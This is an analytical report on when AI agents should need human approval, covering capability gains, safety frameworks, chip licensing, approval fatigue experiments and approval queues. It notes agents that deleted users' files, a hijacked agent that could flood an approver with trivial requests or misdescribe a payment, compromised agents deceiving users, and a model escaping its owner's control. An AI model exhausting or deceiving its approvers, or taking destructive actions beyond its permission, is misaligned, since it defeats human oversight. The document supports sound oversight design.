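Suppose a company's head of security let an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol into the internal network, and the company then switches the agent to GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, compares how well the two models find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, although neither model solved any at the most difficult level. If the head of security allowed the agent in partly because the old model could do little harm on the network, that reason no longer applies.

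Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a system has changed. The step from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra cut the median time to break into Zero Energy by almost two-thirds, despite the small change in version number. An agent can also become more capable while its model stays the same, and a trigger based only on the model's name would miss this. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus the software that runs it and gives it tools and memory, and they note that improving that software draws more ability out of the model. AISI found that letting agents use more computing power also raised their measured capability.

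When a model is updated, it makes more sense to cancel some of its permissions than all of them. The new version could keep reading invoices and drafting replies, while network access and authority over large payments would lapse until the company had tested the new version and a person had confirmed the change. Providers update models often, and some updates fix security flaws. A company that had to renew hundreds of permissions each time would either delay the updates or approve everything without reading it.

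To enforce this, a standing permission has to record the model version it was given to. Schrock's draft requires each approval to record which version of the company's rules applied, and a service could record the model's version in the same way. But when the model runs on the provider's servers, the company depends on the provider to report changes.

This approach fails for a system that keeps learning while it works, because no distinct new version ever replaces the old one. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes letting such a system adapt what it attempts while an external authority still decides which actions it may carry out. In a small simulation, a controller with no assigned goal improved its survival through a physical trick that its designer had not anticipated. The simulation did not test the external authority, but it illustrates why such a system, if approved for its behavior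 in January, may behave differently by June.

### What company safety frameworks require

Large AI developers already use capability thresholds, but only for whole models. A company tests a model for a dangerous ability. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it or, in some cases, developing it further.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels, High and Critical. OpenAI places a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. AISI said its Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating for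 both Astra models.

The safeguards that OpenAI describes for Astra apply to requests and accounts. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk face a stricter policy and more monitoring. These measures mainly address people who misuse the model, so a purchasing agent that used a legitimate account to pay the wrong recipient would not trigger them.

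The 2025 versions of the frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not require a person to confirm each consequential action of an agent. The nearest equivalent was a security measure that Anthropic announced in May 2025. To guard against theft, it requires two people to authorise access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A customer who wants a confirmation step before a payment therefore has to build or buy one, even if the agent runs on a model at the highest capability threshold.

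### Computer chips that need a renewed licence

Some researchers want to tie authorisation to computing power. The specialised chips that train and run advanced models would need a valid licence, and would slow down or stop when it expired.

In offline licensing, a 2024 design by James Petrie, a regulator signs a licence for a particular chip. The chip's built-in software checks the signature and allows a limited amount of use, after which the owner needs another licence. The owner can load licences by hand, so the chip needs no internet connection. The arrangement is fail-closed, meaning that the chip eventually stops if the regulator does nothing. Petrie estimated that existing chips could support a basic version within about a year through a software update, if they had certain common security features. The design was only a proposal, and Petrie acknowledged that someone with physical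 access to a chip might defeat it.

Opponents object most strongly to the central off switch. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could license chips at will, and a failure at the regulator could shut down hospitals and banks along with the dangerous projects. In August 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, argued against building kill switches into its products because they would give attackers a weakness to exploit. Governments may also distrust chips that a foreign regulator can disable. And licences would not affect unlicensed chips already in use unless their owners installed the update.

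A licence is also a very coarse form of permission. The chip cannot distinguish a fraudulent payment from an honest one, and a month-long licence would cover every payment the agent made in that time. Licensing therefore doesn't help a company protect a $500,000 transfer. It suits large training runs better, since they occupy thousands of chips for weeks and a regulator could ask about their purpose at each renewal. It would also limit a model that had escaped its owner's control, as long as the model still needed licensed chips.

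### Autonomy earned by a track record

People who use agents mostly relax their control as they gain experience. Anthropic's measurements, published in February 2026, cover millions of interactions. Among people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between one human instruction and the agent's next stop.)

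Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to find the setting to change this. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session. The default has since changed on several plans, where an automated reviewer now handles approvals, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

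Interruption works only if there is time for it. PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible. That is about 8,000 actions per million that a person could not undo by interrupting afterwards. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

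People disagree about whether agents should get more autonomy as they improve. One view is that an agent should earn autonomy as a new employee does, by doing good work under supervision. Anthropic's figures give this view some support, because its staff got better results while intervening less. The opposing view is that control should tighten as models improve, because a more capable agent can do more harm and evade more safeguards. The same agent may therefore qualify for both more autonomy and tighter control.

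Suppose the agent in the payment example has paid 10,000 invoices of about $1,000 each, and later audits found no mistakes. By the 3/n rule of thumb, the error rate for such invoices is probably below 0.03%. If the approver catches 65% of errors, asking about another invoice would cost about $5 and prevent an average loss of at most 20 cents, so the agent should be allowed to pay these invoices without asking.

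Now the $500,000 payment to Vendor X arrives. Even if the record applied to it in full, an error rate of 0.03% would mean that asking prevents up to $97.50 of loss on average, which is more than the $50 it costs. In general, the number of clean runs needed before a company can stop asking is

n = 3dL/c,

where d is the detection rate, L the possible loss and c the cost of asking. For the $1,000 invoices that comes to 390 payments, perhaps a week's work. For payments of $500,000 it comes to 19,500, and a company that makes two a month would need more than 800 years.

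An agent's record on small invoices is only partial evidence of how it will handle large payments. A fraudster who can deceive the agent once will save the attempt for a large payment, so the record shows little about how the agent copes with a serious attack. Large payments also tend to differ in other ways, with new suppliers, foreign accounts or altered contracts. If a person checked the small invoices while the agent was building its record, some of its success may be due to that person. A faulty or hijacked agent can also behave perfectly below the payment limit and go wrong only above it. Anthropic's three incidents amount to about one in 47,000 test runs, and at that rate an agent would most likely complete 10,000 runs without an incident.

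Tightening every control does no better. If the finance director had to approve every invoice from each new model indefinitely, the company would pay $5 per invoice to check work that had probably improved. It could instead require approval for the new version's first 390 invoices of $1,000 and, if an audit found no errors, let the model handle the rest alone. Under either version, the agent would still need the director's confirmation to pay Vendor X or raise its own limit.

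## What repeated requests do to the approver

Approval fatigue makes it unsafe to rely on the assumption used in most of the examples so far, that an approver catches 65% of dangerous requests whether the request is the first of the day or the sixtieth. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, people caught far fewer than 65% even at the start, and fewer still as they went on.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

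Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, where permission prompts appeared as they do in ordinary use of a coding agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they answered the prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt's text changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if the tester had approved it.

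The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers refused six commands that the reviewer had allowed, so combining their refusals with the reviewer's would have raised the number blocked only to 943.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's refusal rate stayed about the same. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands.

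The experiment has several weaknesses. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a finance director sending the company's money. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made the automated reviewer the default. It does not report how many testers met the dangerous command early or late, or whether the timing was random. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, some of the fall from 17% to 5% reflects which testers reached the fiftieth prompt rather than the effect of answering 50 prompts. An automated reviewer is also better suited to catching an obviously dangerous command than a payment that is wrong for a reason only the director knows.

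Other experiments have found higher detection rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Yan had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task, for example by buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for. The table compares these results with those from Qin and Duan's experiment with cryptocurrency wallets.

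| Experiment | What people were doing | Bad requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding, interrupted by prompts | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Reviewing an agent's actions | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Supervising an assistant for a day | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Qin and Duan, ordinary wallet screen | Deciding what to sign | 2 of 6 | About 65% |

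In the lower three rows, people only had to judge requests, and bad requests were common. A finance director who approves payments between meetings is more like Anthropic's testers, with other work to do and a long run of requests that are nearly all fine. The requests differed too much for a strict comparison, but a company that plans on 65% is probably being optimistic.

People are also bad at spotting trouble when nobody has told them to look for it. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic jobs, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of résumés, with the help of an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, although 75.3% felt confident that they could spot risks from AI.

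### Prompts that people switch off

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect approver would still approve 99.9% of them. Stronger evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work, but only 3% of single prompts. Many of the rejected plans may only mean that the user wanted something different, but the user had to read the plan to know that.

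Many users have stopped answering some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

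*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or had flaws that would let them do so. The paper attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the request, and a few reports involved both. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. One user turned off a protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

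People don't post reports when a prompt works, so these numbers cannot show how often approval fails. But they suggest that missing requests are a more common problem than misread ones. A physical confirmation would have helped in those 80 cases only if the user could not have switched it off, which is another reason to enforce it in the service.

Fatigue is one of several things that reduce attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely they watch an agent also depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent and how much time they have.

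### Code reviewers who approve more and comment less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Each had reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025, long enough to show effects that a single session cannot. A reviewer can approve a change, request corrections or just comment.

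Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first tenth and the last, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the share of reviews that requested corrections halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines also fell, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. However, 28% of reviewers became less approving.

There are at least three possible explanations. The reviewers may have become careless out of habit. They may have had too much to review, since the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Or they may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was good.

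Yu and colleagues think habit is the best explanation. The same projects approved human-written changes less often as the year went on, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. Approval was also more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the date, which counts against the idea that everyone was responding to better agents. Their main argument relies on the comments, because reviewers who had come to trust the code for good reason should have kept inspecting it as closely as before.

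That last step is doubtful. Reviewers usually comment when they want something changed, so better code would get fewer comments and more approvals even from someone who read every line. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality. Their results fit both habituation and justified trust, and only deliberately planted errors, like Anthropic's swapped command, could distinguish between the two.

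*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the harm goes beyond people approving requests because they are tired. It draws on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to step in when it fails. On this view, a finance director who has approved an agent's payments for two years may no longer know what a normal supplier contract looks like. The paper bases its position on earlier research and reports no experiment of its own. Its most distinctive concern is that developers train models on people's approvals. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training may teach agents to write requests that are easy to skim but uninformative.

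### When asking more often makes a system less safe

If every request uses up some attention, a company can make its system less safe by asking too often. Turan built a simple model of this. An approver reviews up to C requests with perfect reliability, and each further request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous one by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With ℓ for the number of requests so far, the reliability is

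r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Suppose the capacity C is 25. After 40 requests the approver is 15 over capacity, so the reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 15, or 70%. After 50 requests it is 50%, and from 65 onwards it stays at 20%.

Turan applied the formula to the same 125 coding-agent actions and risk scores as before. Software let the low-scoring actions through and sent the rest to the simulated approver. Sending too few let dangerous actions run without review, but sending too many tired the approver, who then let dangerous actions pass. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through.

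| Capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it. As Turan notes, the finding follows directly from the formula, so it shows what this kind of fatigue would do but is not evidence that people tire this way. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous, a share no working company would see. The imaginary approver is also far better than Anthropic's testers, whose 17% at the start of a session is below the minimum Turan set for an exhausted approver.

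Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of whether the conclusion holds for worse approvers. Assume that an agent takes 500 actions in a day, that dangerous actions are spread evenly through the day, and that the approver catches 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 requests and 5% after that. If the agent asks about every action, the approver catches about 6% of the dangerous ones. If it asks only about the 50 that seem riskiest, the approver catches 17% of the dangerous actions among them. Asking less is then safer as long as those 50 include at least 37% of the day's dangerous actions. A random 50 would include about 10%, so the trigger has to be fairly good at picking out dangerous actions, but it doesn't have to be close to perfect. Most dangerous actions go through under either policy.

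An attacker can exploit the approver's fatigue. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. If the software sends 88% of routine actions to the approver, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If it sends only 26%, the attacker has no success until there are about 100 harmless actions, and the chance of approval is highest at about 250. Criminals already do something similar to people who confirm logins on a phone. *Implementing Number Matching*, a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes "push bombing", in which an attacker sends repeated prompts until the user approves one by accident or out of annoyance. A hijacked purchasing agent could do the same to a finance director with a stream of trivial requests.

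### What a tired approver costs

Under the cost rule, asking is worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds c/(pd), so the threshold rises as the detection rate d falls. The next table assumes that a question costs $5 (c) and that one action in a thousand is wrong (p). It also assumes that the two lower detection rates, which come from Anthropic's experiment, apply to payments.

| Approver | Detection rate | Loss above which asking pays |
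|---|---|---|
| As in the earlier examples | 65% | About $7,700 |
| Early in a session | 17% | About $29,000 |
| After 50 or more prompts | 5% | $100,000 |

For a $50,000 payment, asking for confirmation early in the session prevents an average loss of $8.50, which justifies the $5 cost of asking. After 50 prompts, asking prevents an average loss of only $2.50 and is no longer worthwhile. The payment is as risky as before, but the approver has become less useful, so the company either bears more risk or needs a better control.

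Routine requests also tire the approver, and the $5 for the approver's time on each one doesn't include that cost. Suppose 50 small requests come before the $500,000 payment to Vendor X, which has the 0.5% chance of error assumed earlier. A fresh approver would prevent an average of $425 in losses on that payment, and a tired one $125. The 50 small requests therefore cost the company $300 in lost protection, or $6 each, which is more than the approver's time was worth. Asking about the large payment is still worthwhile in both cases, because it costs only $50.

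### Several agents and one approver

One person often answers questions from several agents at once, so the order of the questions also matters. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model a manager whose agents each handle one purchase and each lack one fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. An agent can search old records for the fact or ask the manager, who can answer at most one question per period. Each search, each question and each period in which a purchase remains unfinished carries a penalty.

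Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score based on a purchase's urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer alone will always pick the right question, because the best choice depends on what else is waiting. In their example with three purchases, each period of delay costs 4 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. A search has a 75% chance of finding the answer for A, a 10% chance for B and no chance for C. The table shows the total expected cost.

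| Questions waiting | Manager answers A first | Manager answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

When questions A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A because it is urgent. When C joins them, the manager should answer B instead, although nothing about A or B has changed. A's agent will probably find its own answer, and the manager will then be free to answer C.

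So a company that ranks requests only by payment size will sometimes get the order wrong, though the loss can be small. In the larger group, answering A first costs about 4% more than the best choice. Wang and colleagues accept that simple scores can still be useful. Their method, which estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other, cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

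The model is about missing information, and its manager always answers correctly and never tires, so it applies to approvals only indirectly. An agent can look up a delivery time in old records, but not the director's consent to a new payment. In the model's terms, a confirmation is always like C. Agents that share an approver should search harder for facts they can find themselves, to save the approver's attention for confirmations.

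### Whether a physical act restores attention

Pressing a hardware key or giving a fingerprint takes more effort than clicking "Approve", so it might make people stop and think. No published experiment appears to have tested this for AI agents' actions, either with these methods or with typed confirmations, such as typing a database's name before deleting it. The nearest evidence comes from people confirming logins on their phones.

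In 2021, Jubur, Shrestha and colleagues reported in *Bypassing Push-based Second Factor and Passwordless Authentication with Human-Indistinguishable Notifications* that people who could approve a login with one tap accepted between 68% and 83% of an attacker's requests, depending on whether the count included requests with a faked location. One remedy is to show a code on both the computer and the phone and ask the user to approve only if the two match. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025) tested this method in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method* with 65 participants, who each completed 24 logins. The participants approved more than 95% of the genuine logins, but also about half of the fraudulent ones. Six-character codes worked no better than four-character codes, and using a separate computer worked no better than doing everything on the phone.

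Half of the attacks succeeded even though these participants held a second device, were explicitly told to compare, and had to touch the screen to answer. This makes it unlikely that touching something is enough by itself to make people check. The result is not conclusive, because a phone tap is a weaker act than pressing a hardware key, and people may care less about an ordinary login than a payment.

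In number matching, the user has to type the number from the login screen into the phone. CISA recommends it to organisations that cannot yet adopt a phishing-resistant method. It is a good defence against push bombing, because someone who has not tried to log in has no number to type. It would do less against a hijacked agent, which could display the right number beside a false description of the payment. Having the director copy the payee and amount from the invoice onto a trusted keypad is more promising, because the service can reject a payment that does not match what was typed, even if the director is not paying attention.

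Older research on computer warnings offers some support for forced pauses. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) reported on dialogs that briefly held back the risky option and drew the user's eye to the important information. Among people who had grown used to a dialog, those who met such an obstacle were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. Changing how a warning looks also helps. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) describes a study that used brain data and eye tracking to confirm that people tune out warnings as they see more of them. The study also found that slight changes in appearance made people heed warnings 20% more of the time.

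*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reviews work on deliberate pauses, which found that people skimmed when there was too little friction and were burdened unnecessarily when there was too much. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt what the user is doing and take little effort to check. They also found that security warnings often made people trust the agent more, apparently because the warnings made it seem open with them.

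A tap on a hardware key meets only half of Li and colleagues' advice, because it interrupts the person but, if the key has no screen, gives them nothing to check. The person also makes the same movement for a good payment and a bad one, so tapping could easily become a habit. The interruption might well help when requests are rare, although it did not protect the signers at Bybit.

The physical act has a clearer advantage when the approver does nothing. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) found that only about 20% of users changed their password after a message told them of a malicious login, though the accounts were of little value to them. Doing nothing after such a message leaves the attacker in the account, whereas doing nothing at a fail-closed gate stops the payment. Physical confirmation therefore protects a company well when the approver is away or asleep,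 but much less well when the approver is in a hurry.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to send fewer requests, and the arithmetic above supports it, but in the one direct experiment, rules that reduced requests also let more unwanted actions through. Yan compared people who were asked to approve each of an assistant's 18 actions with people who first wrote rules about which kinds of action to allow, ask about or forbid. The rules cut the average number of prompts to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions blocked fell from 59.6% to 39.6%. This was mainly because people accepted 67% of the unwanted actions they saw, compared with 40% among people asked about every action. In a third group, an automated reviewer reduced the prompts to 10, and people accepted 46% of the unwanted actions they saw.

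Perhaps people who had written a rule, or who knew that software had already screened the actions, assumed that the requests they saw were mostly fine. Eighteen prompts in about 11 minutes may also be too few to cause fatigue, so the experiment does not contradict Anthropic's. It does suggest that halving a short list of requests helps little, and that the approver should know why a request has reached them. For example, a request could read "New bank account for Vendor X" instead of "approval needed", so that the director has something specific to check.

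Another way to ask less often is to combine small decisions into one that people will read. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end, and interrupts only for sensitive steps such as reading a password file. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. This works for files because a computer can hold a change back. A payment to a supplier can't be held back once the money has left, but the company can review a batch of payments before sending it.

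There is stronger evidence for giving approvers better descriptions of requests. Hossain and colleagues tested requests that look harmless unless the approver knows what came before. In one case, a user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request passes a quick check. Twenty people used each of four displays.

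| What the approver saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

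Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence seems to have helped further, but the difference from the log was uncertain. The adjusted reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The volunteers were unpaid, and half of the requests they saw were bad, so a busy approver would probably do worse with every display.

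The better display also took twice as long to read as the short description, so in ten minutes a person could answer about 37 short requests or 18 full ones. A company that adopts the full display also needs to cut the number of requests, because approvers faced with twice as much reading may skim. The full display doesn't fit on a hardware wallet's small screen, so it suits a phone that the agent cannot reach. Its statement of consequences has to come from software that tracks what the agent has done, not from the agent.

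A company can find out how attentive its approvers are by planting test requests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors and treating a miss as a sign that the approver needs a break, a change of task or retraining. Anthropic's experiment in effect gave each person one planted request. By the 3/n rule of thumb, an approver who refuses all of 30 planted requests probably misses fewer than one in ten of that kind. Tests may also keep people alert by making bad requests less rare, as the comparison between experiments suggests, though nobody has shown this for agents. Over 90% of the users who perceived the risks in Li and colleagues' simulation said it had made them more cautious, but the study didn't measure what they did later.

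Planted requests use up approvers' attention, and approvers may learn to recognise them and relax about everything else. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could turn to other uses. Physical confirmation adds a technical danger. If the finance director is fooled and signs a planted payment of $500,000, there is now a genuine signature on a payment that must never happen. The service therefore has to mark the request as void in its own records before sending it, and keep that record where neither the agent nor the director can see it.

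Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals by the same person, but they have not tested either idea. If fatigue builds up within a session, changing reviewers after 50 requests could keep the detection rate closer to 17% than 5%. Anthropic measured only single sessions, so nobody knows how long a tired approver needs to recover. A replacement may also know less about Vendor X. Long runs of approvals are poor evidence of carelessness when almost every request is good, because if one request in a thousand is bad, most runs of 500 contain nothing to refuse.

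Adding a second approver helps less than it seems to. If two people each catch 17% of dangerous requests independently, together they catch 31%. If both are tired and catch 5% each, together they catch about 10%, which is less than the 17% one fresh person would catch alone. They may catch even fewer if each relies on the other to read carefully. A second approver is worth having for a few large payments, provided the two people use separate screens and neither gains from a quick approval.

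All of these measures fail if a hijacked agent can send unlimited requests. The service can prevent this failure by limiting how many requests reach an approver each hour and holding the rest unexecuted. The limit will also delay some legitimate payments to suppliers.

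## What waiting for a person costs

Even an attentive approver takes time to answer, so an agent that could send a payment in a second may wait minutes or hours for permission. The earlier examples fixed the cost of asking at $5 or $50, but in practice it depends on how long the answer takes, how many other requests are waiting, and what goes wrong in the meantime.

### From notification to tap

The approver has to notice the request, reach the device, understand the action and confirm it. Nobody seems to have timed all four steps for an agent's actions, but studies of phones and logins give rough figures.

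The time a person takes to notice a request varies most. In *Dismissed! A Detailed Exploration of How Mobile Phone Users Handle Push Notifications*, Pielot, Vradi and Park (2018) logged the notifications of 278 phone users in Spain, who received a median of 56 a day. They also cite two earlier measurements. In one, the median time to click on a notification was 30 seconds, not counting notifications that nobody clicked. In the other, 20 participants clicked on 60% of notifications within ten minutes.

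The approver may then have to find the device. In *A Usability Study of Five Two-Factor Authentication Methods*, Reese, Smith and colleagues (2019) had 72 students log in to a simulated bank nearly every day for two weeks. Most used a second proof of identity, such as a phone or a security key, and about a third mentioned times when they did not have it at hand. The recorded login times exclude any time participants spent searching before they opened the login page.

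The confirmation itself is quick. In the same study, it took a median of 9.1 seconds with a security key and 11.8 seconds with a phone notification. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) found a median of 6.9 seconds across 16,851 phone confirmations at the University of California, Irvine. These people had just typed a password and were expecting the prompt, so a finance director in a meeting would probably take longer.

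| Step | Typical time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 30 seconds to more than 10 minutes | Ordinary phone notifications |
| Reaching the device | Unknown | Students' reports of not having it at hand |
| Understanding | 16 to 39 seconds | The experiment with four displays of an agent's request |
| Confirming | 7 to 12 seconds | Logins |

Someone with the phone in hand might take a little over a minute to confirm, and only a few seconds of that would be the physical act. Replacing a security key with a click would save little time, because most of the delay comes from needing a person at all.

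### What the agent can do meanwhile

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), the standard used in the IBM, Auth0 and Yubico design, lets an agent do other work until the approver answers on a phone. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agent's software sends the login server a request that identifies the approver and can propose an expiry time. The server immediately returns a reference number and contacts the approver's phone. The software can then check back at intervals, wait for a signal that the answer is ready, or have the server deliver the result directly.

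A payment request can carry a message for the approver, but the standard recommends keeping it short and in plain characters, so it can say "Pay Vendor X $500,000" but can't include the terms of a contract. After an approval, the software receives an access token and sometimes a refresh token, which could turn one tap into a standing permission. The server should therefore issue an access token for that payment alone and no refresh token.

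While an agent waits for a person's answer, it can do only the work that doesn't depend on that answer. While the payment to Vendor X waits, a purchasing agent can match other invoices and draft replies, but it can't mark the invoice as paid, tell the supplier that the money is on its way, or arrange a delivery that depends on payment. In Liang and colleagues' A2H protocol, an agent stops immediately when it needs permission for a risky action, pauses only the current line of work when it needs information, and carries on when it is reporting progress. For long waits, the agent can save its state, shut down and resume when the answer arrives. The facts may have changed by then, so the service has to repeat its checks before it pays.

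### Ten agents and one approver

Requests also wait while the approver reviews earlier ones. Suppose ten agents each propose 40 actions an hour, and 2% of those 400 actions need confirmation. The agents then send eight requests an hour to one approver, who can review 20 an hour at an average of three minutes each.

With μ for the number of requests the approver can review per hour and λ for the number that arrive, the average time from request to answer, including the review, is

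1/(μ − λ).

At 2%, 8 requests arrive each hour, and the average is 1/(20 − 8) of an hour, or five minutes. At 4.5%, 18 requests arrive each hour, and the average rises to 1/(20 − 18) of an hour, or 30 minutes.

| Actions that need confirmation | Requests per hour | Share of the approver's time | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 20% | 3.75 minutes |
| 2% | 8 | 40% | 5 minutes |
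| 4% | 16 | 80% | 15 minutes |
| 4.5% | 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 4.9% | 19.6 | 98% | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 20 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that most reviews are short and a few are long, and that one approver handles the requests in order. If every review took exactly three minutes, the averages would be 4 minutes at 2% and 16.5 minutes at 4.5%. The waits would be longer if requests came in bursts, for example if all ten agents started on the morning's invoices at once.

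The calculation also assumes that agents keep working while they wait. When 4.5% of actions need confirmation, an average of nine requests are waiting or under review. If each agent stopped until it had an answer, nine of the ten would be idle, and they could not keep proposing 400 actions an hour. The standard formula for that case gives a shorter queue, with an average wait of about 7.5 minutes, but the agents complete only about 327 actions an hour, 18% fewer than before.

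Finally, the formula applies only if the approver is always on duty. Ten agents that run around the clock at the 2% rate send 192 requests a day, but an approver who works eight hours can review only 160. The backlog grows by 32 requests a day, even though the formula gives an average wait of five minutes.

When an approver is busy, taking slightly more care over each request can make everyone else wait much longer. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this effect and counts the delay to other tasks as part of the burden of each check. In its example, an extra 15 seconds per review adds less than a minute to the average wait when 2% of requests need review, but raises it from 30 minutes to 130 when 4.5% do. The fuller descriptions that helped people catch unsafe requests took about 15 seconds longer to read, so a company needs spare reviewing time before it adopts them.

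*SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing rules on agents, concludes that a company cannot choose its triggers separately from its staffing. It suggests that teaching agents to plan around the rules, and so make fewer requests, can help more than adding approvers. In this example, the two remedies have similar effects. Halving the requests at 4.5% cuts the average to 5.5 minutes, and adding a second approver who shares the queue cuts it to just under 4. Halving the requests requires no second salary and leaves the approver less tired.

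Neither remedy lasts if the number of agents keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed cap on reviewing time, such as 100 hours a week for an institution, and proves that if requests then grow at a steady rate, the share that reviewers can handle falls towards zero. If requests grew by 10% a month, that share would halve in about seven months.

### Two people for one request

A second approver shortens the queue only if either person can answer a request alone. If both have to approve every request, each of them has to review all 18 requests an hour. Getting both approvals then takes an average of an hour if the second person sees the request only after the first has approved it, and about 42 minutes if both receive it at once. The total time spent reviewing doubles in either case.

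Requests also expire more often when two people must both confirm. If each person is independently available before the deadline 90% of the time, at least one is available 99% of the time, but both are available only 81% of the time.

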